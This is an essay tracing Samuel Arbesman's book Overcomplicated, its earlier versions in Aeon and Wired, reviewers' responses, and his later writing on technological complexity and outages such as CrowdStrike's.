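*Overcomplicated* came out in July 2016. In it, Arbesman argues that people have extended and connected their technologies so much that even the experts who build them often can't fully understand them. He doesn't expect this to change. He wants people to study technology as biologists study living things, with neither fear nor awe.

Arbesman had published the first part of this argument in Aeon two and a half years earlier. No Wired column known from outside sources contains it, though one from 2015 comes close.

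### July 8, 2015

Arbesman was writing the book when, on one day, United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the Wall Street Journal's website went down. People on Twitter suspected China or the hacker group Anonymous. Arbesman thought a more likely cause was "a lot of buggy software that no one fully grasped", and he predicted more days like it.

Three serious failures in a day could easily be chance, even if they look like a pattern. Suppose the public would notice a serious failure at any of 100 organizations, and each has one a year, on a random day. That makes an average of 0.27 failures a day. We can use the Poisson formula, which gives the probability of a given number of independent events in a fixed period, to calculate the chance of three or more on any given day. It is about 0.28 percent, or roughly one such day a year. With 200 organizations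 there would be nearly seven such days a year, even if each organization were as reliable as before.

So Arbesman's prediction of more days like July 8 could come true simply because people depend on more systems, which has little to do with how well they understand them.

United also traced its failure to a single router, which had weakened the network connections of several important programs, according to Adrienne LaFrance, who interviewed Arbesman for The Atlantic in August 2016. Low (2016) reposted the interview in *Why People Feel Alone in An Age of Entanglement*. LaFrance added that United had halted flights a month before the router failure because of "automation issues", and that fixing one kind of fault does not protect against another. As with the Fastly outage, engineers hadn't foreseen the router failure but could explain it afterwards.

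### The Entanglement

Arbesman calls the present era the Entanglement, a term he took from the computer scientist Danny Hillis. He told RealClearBooks that it meant a sprawling web of systems that are "not just complicated, but sometimes inexplicable altogether". He counted laws as well as machines among these systems. In 2014 he had noted that the American legal code ran to more than 22 million words, with more than 80,000 links between its sections.

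The philosopher Alva Noë, writing for NPR in KPBS's *Welcome To The Entanglement*, contrasted this idea with the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines become smarter than people and start improving themselves. Machines don't have to be clever to cause trouble in the Entanglement. One of the book's examples is medical equipment that gave patients lethal doses of radiation while "correctly functioning". Asked about the Singularity in his 2016 public session, Arbesman said it might happen, but slowly and not for many decades. He was much more worried about incomprehensible technology, because it already existed.

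Engineers rarely set out to build such systems. They add one piece at a time until they have what programmers call a kluge, a clumsy system that works. Alexander (2016) found this account convincing in *The Rise of the Kluges*, a review of the book for the Wall Street Journal.

People also apply clumsy fixes from outside a system. When experts couldn't say exactly why some Toyotas accelerated, one suggestion was to tell drivers to shift into neutral. *Arbesman insightful, cautionary* (Hughey, 2016) quotes Arbesman's admission that this sounds like "a callous Band-Aid". The advice is still useful, because a driver can follow it without knowing which part of the software is wrong.

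### Thinking like a biologist

Arbesman doubts that anyone will find a single law to explain an airline's computers, as Newton did for falling stones and moving planets, because engineers have built them up over decades, with many accidents along the way. The hosts of *It's Complicated* described such systems as "almost grown". Biologists are used to studying systems like this by observing, collecting exceptions and running experiments, and they learn a great deal without expecting to understand everything.

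They also have to choose a level of detail. A biologist can look at single enzyme molecules or whole organs, and an engineer can look at electrical signals, the overall shape of a program or an entire network. Arbesman does not think any one level is right for every question.

Suppose an airline's booking system sometimes loses reserved seats, and nobody can read all of its code. A team that followed Arbesman's advice might record the route, time and software version for every loss, then sort the losses into kinds, as a naturalist sorts beetles. If most losses of one kind came just after a change of aircraft, the team could turn off automatic seat changes at one airport and see whether the losses stopped there, and so might learn to prevent them long before it understood their cause.

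Alexander agrees that complete understanding is out of reach, but he thinks Arbesman distinguishes too sharply between physicists and biologists. Newton succeeded partly because he admitted he didn't know where gravity came from. The naturalist Carl Linnaeus collected specimens, but he also built a classification meant to cover every living thing. Alexander therefore wants people who study technology to keep looking for grand theories.

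Arbesman's first columns support Alexander here. In the 2012 Lego post, Arbesman described research that found a similar pattern in ant colonies, universities and electronic circuits, which is the sort of general rule that physicists like. He may not disagree with Alexander much, since on his website he now praises "the Linnaean instinct" as "a first step" in developing new fields, and a theory could follow.

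### What he had already written, and where

RealClearBooks was right that Arbesman had approached the subject in Wired. Wired's *“Naches” from our Machines* (2015), which he wrote, appeared on January 29 that year. The website Edge, which put one question a year to scientists and writers, had asked what they thought about machines that think. Arbesman responded by discussing how society should react if such machines ever arrived. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that people might not understand the machines' thoughts or discoveries but could still feel naches, the parental pride he had recommended in Slate in 2013.

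The column and the book share a theme but make different arguments. In 2015 Arbesman was writing about machines that might exist one day, while the book is about cars and stock exchanges that had already behaved in ways their makers didn't expect. The column recommends pride in machines that make discoveries. The book recommends a different feeling, since pride hardly suits a failure that grounds an airline.

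| Idea in the book | In Wired before the book | Elsewhere before the book |
|---|---|---|
| Experts no longer fully understand what they build | No column identified | Aeon, January 2014 |
| Machines may produce results that nobody understands | "Naches" piece, January 2015 | Slate, February 2013 |
| Complex technology resembles living things | Perhaps the ZIP code post, January 2012 | Nautilus, date unknown |
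| People should neither fear technology nor worship it | No column identified | The Hedgehog Review, April 2015 |
| The present is an age of Entanglement | No column identified | Hillis's term |

The Aeon essay is by far the closest to the book. An October blog post in *Technological advancement* (Arbesman, 2014) appears to reprint parts of the essay, including the passage on how railroads forced Americans to adopt standard time zones. Arbesman also wrote there that the number of parts in complicated machines had grown exponentially for 200 years.

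Arbesman reused some of the essay almost word for word. In both the essay and the book, he says that the nightmare is not Skynet, the network that declares war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but systems so messy that nearly any imaginable glitch can happen. He also describes a future of technological ecosystems that nobody understands. In 2014 he wrote that people "seem to be hurtling" toward it, which he changed to "are hurtling" in the book, so he had become a little more certain if the blog copied the essay accurately.

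The other columns have looser connections to the book. Long data covers changes too slow for one generation to notice, and old software becomes hard to understand in a similarly gradual way. A polymath might be able to translate between two engineers who each know only one component. A reader can reasonably make these links now, but there is no evidence that Arbesman made either in Wired.

The book seems to add mainly practical advice. Arbesman had compared software with the genome in Nautilus, but in the book he turned the comparison into a way of working. His website gives no date for his Harvard Business Review essay on the same idea, so the essay could have come before or after the book.

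### What reviewers thought

Most reviewers liked the book. Booklist's *Book Review* (2016) singled out Arbesman's "compelling hopefulness", and Hughey, of Western Kentucky University, found him "decidedly optimistic". Publishers Weekly's *Overcomplicated* (2016) praised the clear prose but expected the book to appeal mostly to readers interested in computer science theory.

In a September 2016 blog post, *Overcomplicated*, one reader took Arbesman's book as an attempt to calm people's fears but finished it more worried than reassured. Arbesman distinguishes mystery, which makes technology look like magic, from wonder, and he recommends wonder and humility. After so many stories about failures that nobody understood, the blogger wrote, this advice "isn't comforting at all!"

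Arbesman was asking for more than acceptance, though it is fair to object that humility won't stop a runaway car. He told LaFrance that it was "too easy" for people to say that everything is magical and give up, and he wanted them to tinker with their devices and to expect bugs. The publisher may have given some readers the wrong idea by telling them to "accept the chaos" in its description of Arbesman's *Overcomplicated*. Arbesman himself wrote more mildly of "cultivating a comfort with these systems".

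Noë asked whether modesty would be enough, and left the question open. In an undated review, *Book*, a software developer agreed with Arbesman but still had to build something that worked the next day. The developer wanted to read about the techniques programmers use to protect themselves from complexity, especially in distributed computing, where many machines share a job.

One of those techniques is to run several copies of a program. If each of three copies is down 1 percent of the time, and they fail independently, all three are down at once only 0.0001 percent of the time. This would have suited the book well as a way to live with partial understanding, because the programmers don't need to know every way a copy can fail.

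The most serious criticism came from Regina Peldszus in New Scientist, in a review that Experientia's *[Book] Overcomplicated (or when systems go feral)* quotes. She liked the comparison with field biologists, but complained that Arbesman left out human agency, even when he wrote about tax law or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She pointed out that people may allow or even encourage systems to become overcomplicated.

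Alexander uses the Challenger disaster as an example of a failure with a clear cause, because investigators found that cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rocket. The stiff O-rings explain why the shuttle broke apart, but not why managers launched it on a freezing morning after engineers had warned them about the cold. If some of the trouble comes from decisions like that one, people could decide differently, and overcomplication is less inevitable than Arbesman suggests.

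Arbesman does not seem to have replied to any of these reviewers directly. He had come closest to Peldszus's point in his 2016 session, shortly before the book came out, when he treated complexity as something people choose. He said it was acceptable as long as people were adding it "intentionally" and were aware of the unexpected consequences.

### After the book

Arbesman has kept to the thesis since. For a talk, *Risk, Resilience, and Technological Complexity*, he borrowed the writer Quinn Norton's remark about an ordinary Windows computer, that "no one person on Earth really knows what all of it is doing". In August 2021 he led Interintellect's *Enlightenment to Entanglement*, a public discussion about technologies that even their builders cannot understand. He also wrote about an internet outage that year for The Atlantic, under the title "Everything Is Overcomplicated".

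A much larger failure followed in July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) reports that the outage affected more than 8.5 million machines and that airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights. Arbesman's essay for The Atlantic had the subtitle "We discover the fragility of our technological infrastructure only when it's too late."

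Raghavan and Schneier blame the market, which rewards companies for what their products do when everything works. They also compare technology with nature, but stress that the internet has too little of the backup found in a healthy ecosystem, where other things usually take over when one fails. Three copies of a program offer little protection if all install the same faulty update.

This is a problem for Arbesman's analogy, since a technology can be as messy as a living thing without being as tough. A biologist could still recognize the danger, which is much like that of planting a whole region with one variety of potato. But somebody has to pay for diversity, which again raises Peldszus's question about human choices.

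Arbesman's third book, *The Magic of Code* (2025), has a different mood. He said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 304*) that public discussion of computers had become hostile, worried or ignorant, and that he wanted to revive the delight he had felt as a child. He compares code to spells because both are text written to make something happen. The book still includes a warning about global variables, familiar from the Toyota case. In stories, knowing a thing's true name gives a magician power over it, and he likens global variables to names with more power than anyone should want.

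He also regretted that people can no longer learn how to build a website by reading the code behind someone else's, as they could in the 1990s. He hoped that AI would let everybody make small programs for themselves or their families. That hope fits awkwardly with *Overcomplicated*. The host, Jim Rutt, said that he had nearly finished a project with AI without looking at the code, so at that point no person understood it. It would matter a great deal if a bank built its software this way, though it matters little for a program that one person uses at home.

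Arbesman has since returned to Wired with "Programmers Aren't So Humble Anymore—Maybe Because Nobody Codes in Perl". Humility was the subject of the last chapter of *Overcomplicated*, "Walking Humbly with Technology", and the Wired title applies it to programmers. He also still writes about his earliest subjects. In July 2026, more than fourteen years after he measured the ZIP code scribble, he published a list of fractal dimensions in *Cabinet of Wonders* that included the coastline of Great Britain, crumpled paper and the surface of a lung.
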